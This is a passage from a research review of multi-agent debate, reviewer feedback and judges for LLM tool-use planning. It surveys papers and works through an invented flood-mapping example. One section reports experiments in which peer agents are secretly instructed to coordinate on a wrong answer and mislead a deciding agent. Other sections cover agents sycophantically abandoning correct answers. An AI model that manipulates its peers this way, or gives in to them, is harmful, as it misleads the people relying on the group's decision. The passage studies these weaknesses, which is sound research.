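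GPT-4o was right on about 91% of the BFCL requests for which a tool exists. If the two rates meant what the text describes, review would have lowered that figure to about 84%, but it rose to 91.8%, so the description can't be right. Ta and colleagues elsewhere define the rates as shares of all test cases, which is also impossible because far fewer than 36.8% of the cases were wrong to begin with. The rates may still be useful for ranking reviewers, but not for predicting how much a reviewer would help.

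The formula suggests that critics help most when the plans they read are often wrong, so they should help more with long tool plans than with the single calls in BFCL. On GeoPlan-bench, for example, GPT-4o-mini's chain-of-thought plans contained only 40% of the essential tools, so a critic would have many omissions to correct.

### The reviewer's instructions

More detailed instructions improved selection and grading on τ²-Bench but made feedback worse. On BFCL, the detailed prompt erased feedback's entire gain on requests that no tool can handle. This may be because the prompt calls for a charitable reading of the agent's response, while a reviewer that tends to object is more often right when every possible call is wrong. But GPT-4o with the detailed prompt scored 84.6% on this category in one of Ta and colleagues' experiments and 90.4% in another, so differences of a few points may not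 mean much.

A program also rewrote the reviewer's prompt repeatedly in response to the reviewer's mistakes. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens and came to include rules such as preferring the smallest number of calls that gives the requested result, and rejecting a call if the agent had made up a required value. With GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% when a tool fitted the request and from 87.6% to 90.4% when none did. On the part of BFCL that comes from real users, the reviewer with the rewritten prompt raised accuracy on impossible requests from 77.6% to 83.6% compared with no reviewer, but lowered it slightly on the others, from 79.2% to 78.5%.

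Reviewer feedback also increased the average response time on BFCL from 1.3 to 7.9 seconds and the average duration of a τ²-Bench conversation from 159 to 384 seconds.

### Review before and after a tool runs

In *Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe ConAgents, a system in which one agent chooses the next tool, a second writes the code to call it and a third reviews both. The reviewer can send a planned step back up to three times before the code runs. It can then send the code back up to three times after seeing its result or error message. All three agents used GPT-3.5.

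Shi and colleagues removed each kind of review in turn. Without review of the plan, the success rate fell from 79% to 77% on tasks with a film database and from 71% to 68% on tasks with Spotify. Without review of the code, it fell to 75% and 65%. The model is very old and the differences are small, but they suggest that a critic does better when given a result or an error message. In another version, the reviewer stepped in only when a call had failed. This did almost as well as reviewing every step, with a 78% success rate on the film tasks.

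The reviewer's mistakes also matter for debates about plans. In a sample of fifty runs, it gave wrong feedback in fewer than 5% of tasks. Its main weakness was missing errors, especially in plans that sounded clear and plausible but lacked an argument the tool required. Such errors can't appear in Li and colleagues' lists, which contain only tool names.

### Naming the first wrong step

Asking a critic for something specific may produce better criticism than asking for general strengths and weaknesses. In *PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a critic reads another agent's answer and reasoning, names the first incorrect step and proposes a correction for that step only. The prompt instructs the critic to ignore whether the other agent's answer matches its own. The recipient then accepts or rejects each critique in a separate call and gives a one-sentence reason.

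Feng and colleagues put critique and revision in separate calls, so they could count how often agents accepted criticism, which was 61% of the time. With PEAR, 33.9% of the updates that started from a wrong answer ended on the right one, and 9.6% of those that started from a right answer ended on a wrong one. In fully connected debate, where every agent hears from every other agent, the rates were 32.6% and 11.8%. By the formula above, PEAR raises accuracy as long as fewer than about 78% of the answers are right beforehand, compared with 73% for fully connected debate. These rates are averages over several models and datasets, so the threshold for any particular task could be quite different.

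PEAR also changes which agents criticise each other. Each of its five agents receives critiques from two others per round, and the program preferentially pairs confident critics with less confident agents they disagree with. PEAR's average accuracy on maths and general questions was 70.1%, against 62.0% for fully connected debate. Feng and colleagues' ablations varied only how critics were paired with recipients, so they don't show whether naming the first wrong step contributed to the gain.

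This format is attractive for tool plans because later steps depend on earlier ones. The first wrong step in flood draft 1 is `segment_water`, which receives an uncorrected image. Correcting the image before that step also repairs the input to `detect_roads`. The format suits draft 3 less well. The first questionable step there is a needless but harmless web search, and a critic limited to one step might criticize only that. The serious problem is that the plan lacks a final overlay step, which the critic can't name because it isn't in the plan. A version for tool plans would also need to have the critic look for missing steps separately.

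### Passing on only some of the messages

Debaters may also get more out of the round if they read less. When several plans are nearly the same, the prompt becomes longer without containing many new ideas. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, describe the problem with a standard formula. If *N* answers are equally reliable and each pair has correlation *ρ*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

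$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. Four answers with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. The formula applies to numerical estimates, and a list of tools is not one, but the general point carries over to near-identical plans.

The method adds a filter between rounds. In a separate call, the model reads all the answers and picks those that disagree most with one another and with the majority. It returns only the numbers of the chosen answers, and the program passes those answers to the debaters unchanged. The debaters also see the majority answer and a measure of how uncertain each answer is. Passing on the original wording matters for small models. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 74.7% with this method and 57.0% when the filter wrote out the messages itself.

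With the filter and four debaters, average accuracy over six question sets was 2 to 3 points higher than in ordinary debate for three of the four models, and almost 10 points higher for Qwen2.5-3B. That model did unusually badly in ordinary debate, scoring 54.3%, compared with 61.4% for a simple vote over the opening answers and 64.0% for debate with the filter.

It is less clear that disagreement is the reason for the improvement. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.3% in an ordinary debate and 79.7% with the full method, but 73.0% when the filter kept the most *similar* answers. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something else, perhaps the information about the majority and the uncertainty, or a shorter prompt. All four models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may cope better with repetitive messages.

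On the flood task, such a filter would probably drop draft 1, since it is exactly the plan that a majority vote on each tool returns. Nothing would be lost, because drafts 2 and 3 together contain all of its tools and both corrections it lacks. But those drafts also contain the two needless tools, so the debaters would still have to work out which unusual suggestions are good. With only three debaters and such short lists, the filter would save very little reading and would require an extra call.

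## How agents revise their plans after reading others

In a critique round, each debater returns a complete new list without noting what it changed. The only way to see how reading the other plans affected a debater is to compare its new list with its previous one.

### Revision as edits to a list

A debater can make any revision with four kinds of edit: inserting a tool, deleting one, substituting one for another in the same place, or moving one to a different place. A substitution or a move is a deletion plus an insertion, but separate names are useful because the edits repair different mistakes. An insertion adds a missing prerequisite, and a deletion removes a needless tool. A substitution replaces an invented name such as `segment_coastal_erosion`, and a move fixes the order when a regression runs before the yield figures exist.

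Debater 1's draft for the flood task contains four of the eight tools in the catalogue. There are 49 possible single edits to it: deleting a tool (4 edits), inserting an unused tool in any of five places (20), replacing a listed tool with an unused one (16), or moving a tool (9 different results). Only two of these, inserting `correct_geometry` or `mask_clouds` right after the download, lead straight towards a correct plan. With a catalogue of a hundred tools, the same draft would have 877 possible edits. Reading the other drafts narrows these to a handful of suggestions.

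### Two ways to revise the flood drafts

In the invented drafts, only debater 2 corrects the geometry and only debater 3 masks the clouds. The first critique round could go either of these ways:

| | The corrections spread | The corrections disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 | inserts `correct_geometry` and `mask_clouds` | changes nothing |
| Debater 2 | inserts `mask_clouds` and `detect_roads`, deletes `write_report` | inserts `detect_roads`, deletes `correct_geometry` and `write_report` |
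| Debater 3 | inserts `correct_geometry` and `overlay_layers`, deletes `web_search` | inserts `overlay_layers`, deletes `mask_clouds` and `web_search` |
| Everyone's new plan | all six needed tools | download, water layer, road layer, overlay |

For the corrections to spread, debater 1 has to take the two missing tools from the other drafts and insert both before `segment_water`. These insertions complete the plan, but both go against the majority.

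The debaters lose the corrections if they treat the other drafts as votes. Debater 2 sees that no other draft includes `correct_geometry`, concludes that the step is unnecessary and deletes it. Debater 3 deletes `mask_clouds` for the same reason. This is conformity, since nobody has given a reason against either tool. The debaters also remove the report and the web search and add the missing road layer and overlay, so four of their six edits are right. But all three now hold debater 1's original draft, which a majority vote would have returned without any critique. In the next round, the two corrections appear only in the debate history, in drafts that the debaters have abandoned.

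### Counting the changes

An answer can go from right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right or wrong to wrong. If *N* is the number of answers and $n_{WR}$ and $n_{RW}$ count the wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{n_{WR} - n_{RW}}{N}.$$

For a tool plan, an "answer" can mean the whole list of tools or the decision to include or omit a single tool. Three debaters choosing from eight tools make 24 such decisions, and 16 of them are correct in the opening drafts.

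| | Right to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections spread, 24 decisions | 16 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Corrections disappear, 24 decisions | 14 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrections spread, 3 whole plans | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrections disappear, 3 whole plans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

When the corrections disappear, the debaters still end with 18 right decisions, two more than they started with. A score averaged over tools would improve, even though the group has discarded the two suggestions it needed most. Counting correct plans would also hide the loss by showing no change, because all three plans were wrong before and are still wrong after.

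*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) defines two rates that distinguish these cases better. The *beneficial correction rate* is the share of wrong minority answers that change to a right majority answer in the next round, and the *harmful conformity rate* is the share of right minority answers that change to a wrong majority answer. When each tool in the flood drafts counts as a separate answer, the beneficial correction rate is 100% in both cases, but the harmful conformity rate is 0% if the corrections spread and 100% if they disappear.

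### What agreement is worth

Both versions of the flood debate end with three identical lists. Agreement is evidence of correctness only if groups with the right answer agree more often than groups with a wrong one. Debaters who read one another's answers nearly always end up agreeing, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), which tested question answering, 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous by round twelve when members read one another's answers, compared with about 36% when members only reflected on their own.

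If 94% of such groups end in unanimous agreement and 60% of all groups end on the right answer, then at most 64% (60/94) of the unanimous groups can be right. Learning that a group agreed therefore raises the chance that its answer is right only slightly, from 60% to at most 64%. Groups in that study usually settled on the answer that already had the most support, and this was also the most common way they came to agree on a wrong answer.

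*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) tracked how seven model judges changed their verdicts on candidate solutions after seeing one another's opinions. In 260 of the 270 cases where a judge changed its verdict and its peers had a majority view, the judge moved towards that view. Every judge changed its verdict at least as often when the peer opinions were fabricated as when they were real, which is hard to explain by the majority usually being right and having better arguments.

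Agreement and accuracy can also rise together. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three agents debated 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Unanimity and majority-vote accuracy both rose until about the fourth round and then levelled off. Without the answer key, though, nobody could have distinguished this debate from one converging on wrong answers.

### Misleading peers and tool decisions

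Most studies of conformity between models use exam or trivia questions. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) also uses questions about tools, taken from MetaTool, a 2023 benchmark. *Tool awareness* has 1,040 yes-or-no questions about whether a request needs an external tool, and *tool selection* has 995 questions about choosing the right tool from ten similar ones.

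In each trial, one deciding agent reads the answers and one-sentence reasons of five peers, then answers without explaining itself. Some peers have secret instructions to argue for the same wrong option, while the others answer honestly. There is only one round and nobody replies, so this isn't a full debate. Ko and colleagues varied the number of misleading peers, their ability, the length of their arguments and their persuasive style. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy, in per cent, when all the agents are copies of one model.

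| Task and model | Alone | Five honest peers | One misleading | Two misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, GPT-4o | 80.9 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 72.5 |
| Awareness, GPT-4o mini | 72.6 | 74.8 | 69.4 | 56.6 |
| Awareness, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 75.2 | 70.6 | 61.0 |
| Awareness, Qwen2.5 14B | 55.6 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 40.9 |
| Selection, GPT-4o | 77.5 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Selection, GPT-4o mini | 80.4 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 78.1 |
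| Selection, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.2 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| Selection, Qwen2.5 14B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 68.2 |

Honest peers helped a little or made no difference. Two misleading peers sharply lowered accuracy on tool awareness, probably because honest peers make mistakes too, and on a yes-or-no question one such mistake then gives the wrong answer a majority. With three misleading peers, Qwen2.5 14B fell to 8.8% on tool awareness, far below the 50% it would get by guessing, but only to 58.7% on tool selection. An agent that only counted votes would score zero on both. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than the 14B model, with 46.4% on tool awareness and 69.5% on tool selection.

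The two tasks may differ so much because the selection prompt includes a description of every tool, which gives the agent something to check its peers' answers against. The awareness prompt has only the user's request. If that's the reason, debaters should resist pressure fairly well when they choose between two similar tools, and less well when they decide whether a step like cloud masking is needed. MetaTool's questions are about single tools, so this is only a guess for longer plans.

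Stronger peers were more misleading. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 46.4% to 28.0% on awareness and from 69.5% to 61.4% on selection when its three misleading peers were the 14B version instead of copies of itself. GPT-4o is more capable than the 14B version but did less harm. With three misleading GPT-4o peers, the 7B model scored 32.8% and 65.6%. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model finds arguments from its own family more persuasive. The 14B version's accuracy recovered to 39.0% and 66.0% when its three misleading peers were the weaker 7B model.

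On tool-use tasks, accuracy fell by only 0.9 to 2.5 points when a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. The same change lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy by about ten points on questions about social bias whose text contained the answer. On exam questions, the 14B model was also more easily misled when peers stressed their expertise or presented their case as formal logic, while style had little effect on the 7B model.

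Misleading peers can also sway reasoning models. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.0% on one set of ambiguous questions about race when its peers were honest, but 66.8% with three misleading peers and 27.8% with five.

These experiments probably overstate the danger to an ordinary debate, because the misleading peers coordinate perfectly and the deciding agent is told to combine its peers' views into a conclusion. The deciding agent also has no earlier answer of its own, which makes it more like a judge than a debater. But copies of one model often make the same honest mistake, and a lone dissenter then faces similar pressure.

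One proposed remedy is to hide who wrote each answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) distinguishes sycophancy, or giving extra weight to other agents' answers, from self-bias, or giving extra weight to one's own earlier answer. If the answers are anonymous, an agent can't apply either bias because it doesn't know which answer is its own. Anonymity may reduce deference to particular agents, but debater 2 in the flood example would still see that only one plan in three contains `correct_geometry`. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, peers were identified only by number and their answers came in random order, yet a misleading majority still brought Qwen2.5 14B down to 8.8% on tool awareness.

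### Right answers lost in debate

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested full debates in which every agent tries to be right. Teams of three agents answered questions, debated for two rounds and then took a majority vote. All the questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school maths). The table compares a vote on the opening answers with a vote after the debate, and each figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions each.

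| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral 7B | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across ten teams and three datasets, debate lowered accuracy in 21 comparisons and raised it in 9. The worst losses came from weak models. On these datasets, debate among three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the team that Li and colleagues used for tool plans, changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction, well within the uncertainty.

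More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no one else on the team shared it. Debaters 2 and 3 are in this position with their corrections. Social pressure may explain this, but a question that only one agent answers correctly is also likely to be hard, so that agent may have been unsure to begin with.

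Requiring reasons didn't prevent these losses. The debate prompt told each agent to examine its own solution and the others' and to explain its reasoning. No version omitted this instruction, so we can't tell whether giving reasons reduced the losses. PEAR, which requires a reason for accepting or rejecting each critique, lost slightly fewer right answers than fully connected debate, but it also changed who criticised whom. Reasons can at least expose conformity. When Ko and colleagues had a deciding agent explain one of its mistakes, the explanation began with what most of the responses suggested.

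Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. This did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers the agents abandoned, and in many cases the number rose.

### Changes that peers did not cause

Agents sometimes change their answers even without seeing their peers' answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared agents that saw their peers' answers with agents that only reflected on their own. Reflection alone changed 37.0% of answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 39.2% on GPQA-Diamond. Of the MMLU-Pro answers that stayed the same under reflection, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw its peers' answers but not their reasons. The study's term for this is strict conformity.

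Of the 2,436 answers that changed after an agent saw its peers' choices, 55.1% also changed under reflection and 39.4% met the strict definition of conformity. Counting every change as conformity would therefore overstate it by a factor of two and a half. The wording of the request also affects how often models revise. On GPQA-Diamond, they changed 8.8% of their answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A prompt that asks debaters to improve their tool lists, as Li and colleagues' does, may therefore cause some edits regardless of what the other lists contain. Measuring how many would require each debater to revise its list once without seeing the others.

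*Silent Dissent* (2026) reports an extreme case of agents changing their answers without copying a peer, in debates about facts among three copies of a model. Of 648 agents that were right in the first debate round, 414 later switched to an answer that no peer had given in that round, and only 2 adopted a peer's answer. The cause is unknown, but it wasn't conformity. The study also found that models that did give in to a majority still represented their original premise internally. If the same holds for tool plans, a debater that deletes `mask_clouds` under pressure may still have the knowledge that led it to include the tool.

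### Telling debaters to disagree

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind ReAct, studied sycophancy between debaters in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They define it as excessive agreement that puts harmony before the task. They ran five-round debates on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In cases where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, they measured how often the debate ended without all the agents choosing the right answer.

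Three copies of Qwen failed in 31.7% of these cases on MMLU-Pro and 43.4% on CommonsenseQA. Two copies of Llama failed in 86.4% on CommonsenseQA. That figure includes debates that ended in disagreement, so not every failure means that an agent gave up a right answer. Debate still helped overall, with the three copies of Qwen scoring 72.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 66.5% for one copy.

GPT-5-mini scored each debater's sycophancy from 0 to 100, based on how far it echoed the others without independent reasoning. Across the CommonsenseQA teams, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned right answers. The correlation is less impressive because the two measures partly overlap. The scoring instructions count a switch to another agent's answer without independent reasoning as a sign of sycophancy.

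The experiment tested disagreement as a remedy by prompting each debater with one of eight personalities, from a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" who puts agreement before accuracy. This table shows the results for pairs of debaters on CommonsenseQA.

| Pair | No personality | Worst combination | Best combination | Best single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
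| Qwen and Llama | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% | 85.5% |

Two peacemakers gave the worst result for the Qwen pair, and two troublemakers gave the best result for the mixed pair. Other successful teams combined a troublemaker with a more agreeable partner. But the best combination improved on the ordinary prompt by only 0.3 points for one pair and 1.1 for the other, and neither pair matched a single copy of Qwen. With 45 combinations for the first pair and 81 for the second, the best would probably beat the baseline slightly by chance. Personalities mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where the best and worst combinations for one mixed pair differed by 5.9 points. These results are a good reason to avoid making debaters agreeable, but a weak reason to add a designated dissenter. Yao and colleagues tested only question answering, where the worst a dissenter can do is defend a wrong option. In a debate over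 tool plans, a dissenter could also keep proposing unnecessary steps.

### Relationships as pressure to agree

Prompts can also create pressure by describing how the agents relate to one another. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) kept the debate rules the same but added text to the prompts about how favourably agents regard each other, how much they trust each other's statements, or how they respond to each other's opinions (*influence*, in the study's terms). Teams of three different models answered once independently and then revised twice.

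The clearest results come from a team of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Mixtral 8x22B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Changing the influence statements from fully negative to fully positive raised the share of initial disagreements that ended in consensus from 33.8% to 76.9%. Consensus on a right answer rose from about 23% to 45% of initial disagreements, and consensus on a wrong answer rose from 11.2% to 32.0%. The share of consensuses that were right fell from 66.9% to 58.4%.

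Statements about the agents' relationships rarely made a team more accurate than leaving them out. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, fully positive statements gave lower accuracy than the unmodified prompt in 10 of 12 comparisons, with one tie and one improvement. Even telling the agents that their relationships were neutral lowered accuracy in all 12. Shen and colleagues recommend leaving relationships out of the prompt when accuracy is the goal, unless a test on the task at hand favours including them. They didn't test agents that use tools, but the advice is easy to follow in a debate about tool plans. Agents can assess the strengths and weaknesses of each plan without being told that its author is a trusted colleague.

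## The judge that writes the final trajectory

After two critique rounds, the debaters may still have three different lists, but the program needs one. Li and colleagues make a tenth and final model call to a judge that writes it.

Du and colleagues' original debates had no judge. Liang and colleagues added one the same year, 2023, in debates where one model argued for an answer and another argued against it. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), the judge made the final decision after at most five rounds. Liang and colleagues wanted to prevent what they called degeneration of thought, in which a model that has become confident in a wrong answer can't find a new one by reflecting on it. The same review cites an experiment by Xiong and colleagues in which a judge did better than a majority vote at settling debates that had ended without agreement.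 The drawback of a judge is that one model makes the whole decision, so any bias it has can directly affect the result.

### What the judge reads and returns

Li and colleagues' prompt introduces the model as a "judge/summarizer" and supplies the question, the tool catalogue and the debate history. The judge must return only a list of tool names. The prompt contains no criteria for a good plan and no instruction to use only tools from the catalogue.

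The judge has everything a debater had in the opening round, so it could ignore the debate and write its own plan. Since it gives no reasons, nobody could tell from the output whether it had.

The judge also lets invented tools through. Li and colleagues print twenty of the debate's final plans, and six of them contain at least one tool name that isn't in the catalogue. A plan for assessing earthquake damage includes `detect_individual_buildings` and `assess_infrastructure_damage`, but the real tools are `segment_individual_buildings` and `evaluate_infrastructure_damage`. Li and colleagues picked most of these cases because one of the planners did unusually well or badly on them, so the share on the whole benchmark may differ. Either a debater or the judge may have made up the names, but the judge had the catalogue in its prompt and could have corrected them.

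It is less clear how much of the debate the judge reads. Li and colleagues' formula for the last step is

$$A_{\text{final}} = J(S_{N-1}),$$

where *N* is the number of the judge's round. The opening is round 0 and the critique rounds are 1 and 2, so the judge acts in round 3 and receives $S_2$, the three answers from the last critique round. But the published prompt has a slot labelled "Complete Debate History", which would hold all nine answers. Li and colleagues don't mention the difference. The prompt looks like a copy from the program's code, so it is probably the better guide to what they ran.

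Whether the judge reads the complete history or only the last round matters if the debaters have abandoned a good idea. In the version of the flood debate where the corrections disappear, the last round contains three identical plans, none of which includes `correct_geometry` or `mask_clouds`. The complete history includes each correction in one of its nine lists, so a judge that reads it could restore both. But `web_search` and `write_report` also appear in one list each, so the judge still has to decide which of the four belong in the plan.

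The complete history also includes the comments that led to each change, but it repeats whatever the debaters never questioned. A tool that all three listed from the start appears nine times, which may look like strong support even if it only reflects one model's tendency.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to read more than the final answers. An agent with web tools attempted each question eight times independently, and the same model then combined the attempts into one answer. In three separate setups, the model read only the eight final answers, read a summary of each attempt, or used search tools to look up particular steps in the full record. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks.

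| Model | One attempt | Final answers only | Summaries | Looking up steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30.0 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.2 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.0 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 57.3 |

Access to the full record helped all three models, while summaries did slightly worse than final answers alone and cost much more to produce. The records in Lee and colleagues' experiments contain search results and web pages, which can show that an answer is wrong. Li and colleagues' judge would probably gain less from the full history, because the earlier rounds of a debate over unexecuted plans contain only opinions.

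### Four ways to end the debate

A judge that writes a new list is only one option. Suppose the flood debate goes a third way, and the debaters finish with these lists:

- Debater 1 has the download, geometric correction, water layer, road layer and overlay.
- Debater 2 has the same five tools, followed by `write_report`.
- Debater 3 has the download, geometric correction, cloud masking, water layer and road layer, but no overlay.

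| Ending | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match vote | The most common complete list wins | None, because all three lists differ |
| Vote on each tool | Keep every tool that at least two debaters list | Debater 1's plan, without cloud masking |
| Selection | The judge picks one debater's list | A plan without cloud masking or a plan without the overlay |
| Synthesis | The judge writes a new list | Possibly the correct six-tool plan |

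An exact-match vote works for numerical answers but often fails for sequences, even when every debater is right. The flood task has four valid orders. If three debaters list the six correct tools and each picks one of these orders at random, the chance that no two lists match is 3/4 × 2/4 = 37.5%. Ignoring the order would solve this problem, but not the disagreement over `write_report`.

Voting on each tool always gives a result, but it doesn't put the tools in order, so the program needs a second rule for that. Voting can also break prerequisites that every debater respected. Suppose three plans measure erosion along the same coast. One gets its images with `download_satellite_imagery`, another uses `download_file`, and the third assumes that the user already has the images. All three then run `cloud_mask_removal` and `assess_coastal_erosion`. Each download tool gets one vote and each later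 tool gets three, so the resulting plan includes the analysis but no download, even though two of the three debaters had included one.

This happens only when different tools can meet the same need. If `mask_clouds` is the only tool that can prepare an image for `segment_water`, and every list that includes `segment_water` also includes `mask_clouds`, then `mask_clouds` has at least as many votes, so a majority vote that keeps `segment_water` also keeps `mask_clouds`. The flood vote fails simply because two of the three debaters omitted the masking.

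A judge that selects a debater's plan keeps it intact, including its order, so it can't create this kind of gap. But in the flood example, every available plan is incomplete.

With synthesis, the judge can start from debater 1's list and insert debater 3's `mask_clouds` before `segment_water`. It can also make new mistakes, such as putting `mask_clouds` after `segment_water` or keeping the unnecessary report. If the debaters already agree on the correct plan, the other three methods return it unchanged, while a judge that writes a new list can only match it or make it worse.

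### Picking a plan or writing a new one

Yao and colleagues used a selecting judge in their study of sycophancy. Their prompt requires the judge to choose one of two agents' answers, with a brief reason and a confidence of high, medium or low. For any judge of this kind,

$$P(\text{final answer is right}) \le P(\text{at least one candidate is right}).$$

The same limit applied to Ta and colleagues' reviewer when it picked one of several candidate tool calls. Synthesis does not have this limit. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, MiniMax-M2.5 combined eight attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash at each question in BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions. It answered more questions correctly than GLM had across all eight attempts, so some of its correct answers must have been ones that no attempt had reached. MiniMax is the better model on these questions, so it may have used its own ability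 as well as combining partial findings.

Another of their benchmarks, DeepSearchQA, is more like a tool list because each answer is a set of items and is correct only if the whole set is. Lee and colleagues point out that majority voting doesn't work for answers like these. The table compares writing a new answer against picking the attempt with the highest stated confidence.

| Model | One attempt | Most confident of eight | New answer from the eight final answers | New answer after looking up steps |
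|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 32.4% | 35.3% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 49.3% | 57.3% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.4% | 64.0% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

When the model saw only the final answers, synthesis was much better than selection for GLM, somewhat better for Qwen and slightly worse for MiniMax. The two-point difference for MiniMax is three questions out of 150. The comparison favours synthesis because the selection rule used only stated confidence, without comparing the answers. A judge that read all eight answers might have picked better.

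Synthesis can also lose good material. On a benchmark of long research reports, GLM scored 37.5 with a single attempt and 31.7 when it wrote a new report from summaries of eight attempts. A judge that condenses nine tool lists into one could similarly drop a step that one debater had good reason to include.

### A selecting judge against debate without a judge

The most direct comparison between selection and debate comes from optimisation modelling. The task is to turn a written problem, such as finding the cheapest mix of two paints, into variables, constraints and a quantity to minimise, then write code for a solver to compute the best value. In *From Soliloquy to Agora*, Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) built two teams of agents for this, one on GPT-4o and one on DeepSeek-V3.

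Each team first writes and runs its own program. If the results differ, the teams read each other's formulations, code and results and revise their own, for up to three rounds. The debate ends when both programs return nearly the same value. If they never do, the system takes the answer of the team whose solution changed least between the last two rounds. Lin and colleagues call this debate decentralised because no judge takes part.

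For comparison, two judges each read the two teams' initial solutions and picked one. One judge was DeepSeek-V3 itself and the other was GenPRM, a model trained to assess solutions to optimisation problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three benchmarks.

| Method | ComplexLP | IndustryOR | OPT-Principled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o team alone | 79.3 | 60.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 team alone | 78.4 | 71.0 | 63.0 |
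| DeepSeek-V3 selects | 80.2 | 65.0 | 52.0 |
| GenPRM selects | 79.3 | 70.0 | 59.0 |
| Decentralised debate | 81.1 | 74.0 | 70.0 |

On IndustryOR and OPT-Principled, both judges did worse than always taking the DeepSeek-V3 team's answer. On ComplexLP, where the teams were about equally good, selection made little difference.

Lin and colleagues also break down the results for OPT-Principled. Both teams were right at first on 36% of the tasks, exactly one was right on 30%, and both were wrong on 34%. A judge that only picks between the two solutions could therefore have scored at most 66%. Their counts imply a hundred tasks, so the judge's choice mattered on 30. DeepSeek-V3 picked the right solution in 16 of those, about the same as chance. GenPRM picked it in 23, and the debate ended on the right answer in 26. The debate also solved eight of the tasks that both teams had first got wrong,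 which a judge that only picks between solutions could not have done.

The breakdown doesn't match the table. In the breakdown, the GPT-4o team was right on 42% of the tasks and the DeepSeek-V3 team on 60%, but the table gives 32% and 63%. If the breakdown is right, GenPRM's 59% is only one point below the better team, while DeepSeek-V3's selection is still eight points below it.

The other problem is that the debate may have drawn on more stored cases than the teams that produced the judges' candidates. Lin and colleagues' full system stores past solutions, debugging and debates, and retrieves similar cases for new problems. Without the stored debates, its score on OPT-Principled fell from 70% to 67%. Without the stored debugging as well, it fell to 59%. For the candidates that the judges chose from, Lin and colleagues mention only the stored solutions. If the teams that produced those candidates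 had no debugging memory, the fair comparison is 59% for debate and 59% for selection by GenPRM.

The limit on selection follows from logic, so it applies to tool plans as it does to any other task. Judges will probably also struggle to tell a right plan from a wrong one, because a list of tool names contains less to check than a full formulation with code.

The advantage of debate is less likely to carry over. Lin and colleagues' teams ran their code after every revision and got either a value or an error message, while Li and colleagues' debaters got no feedback on whether a plan works. The solver also makes agreement easy to detect, whereas two good tool lists may never match. Lin and colleagues' teams used different models, while Li and colleagues' debaters were copies of one. Lin and colleagues' experiment also has no judge that writes a new solution, so it can't show whether a judge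 like Li and colleagues' is better or worse than none.

Even with a solver, agreement can take several rounds. In the paint problem, one team allowed fractions of a can and got a cost of $68.06, while the other required whole cans and got $78.00. In the first round, each team adopted the other's approach, so they still disagreed. They settled on whole cans in the third round. Debaters who revise their tool lists at the same time could likewise swap plans. A judge would at least end such a debate.

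### What influences a judge

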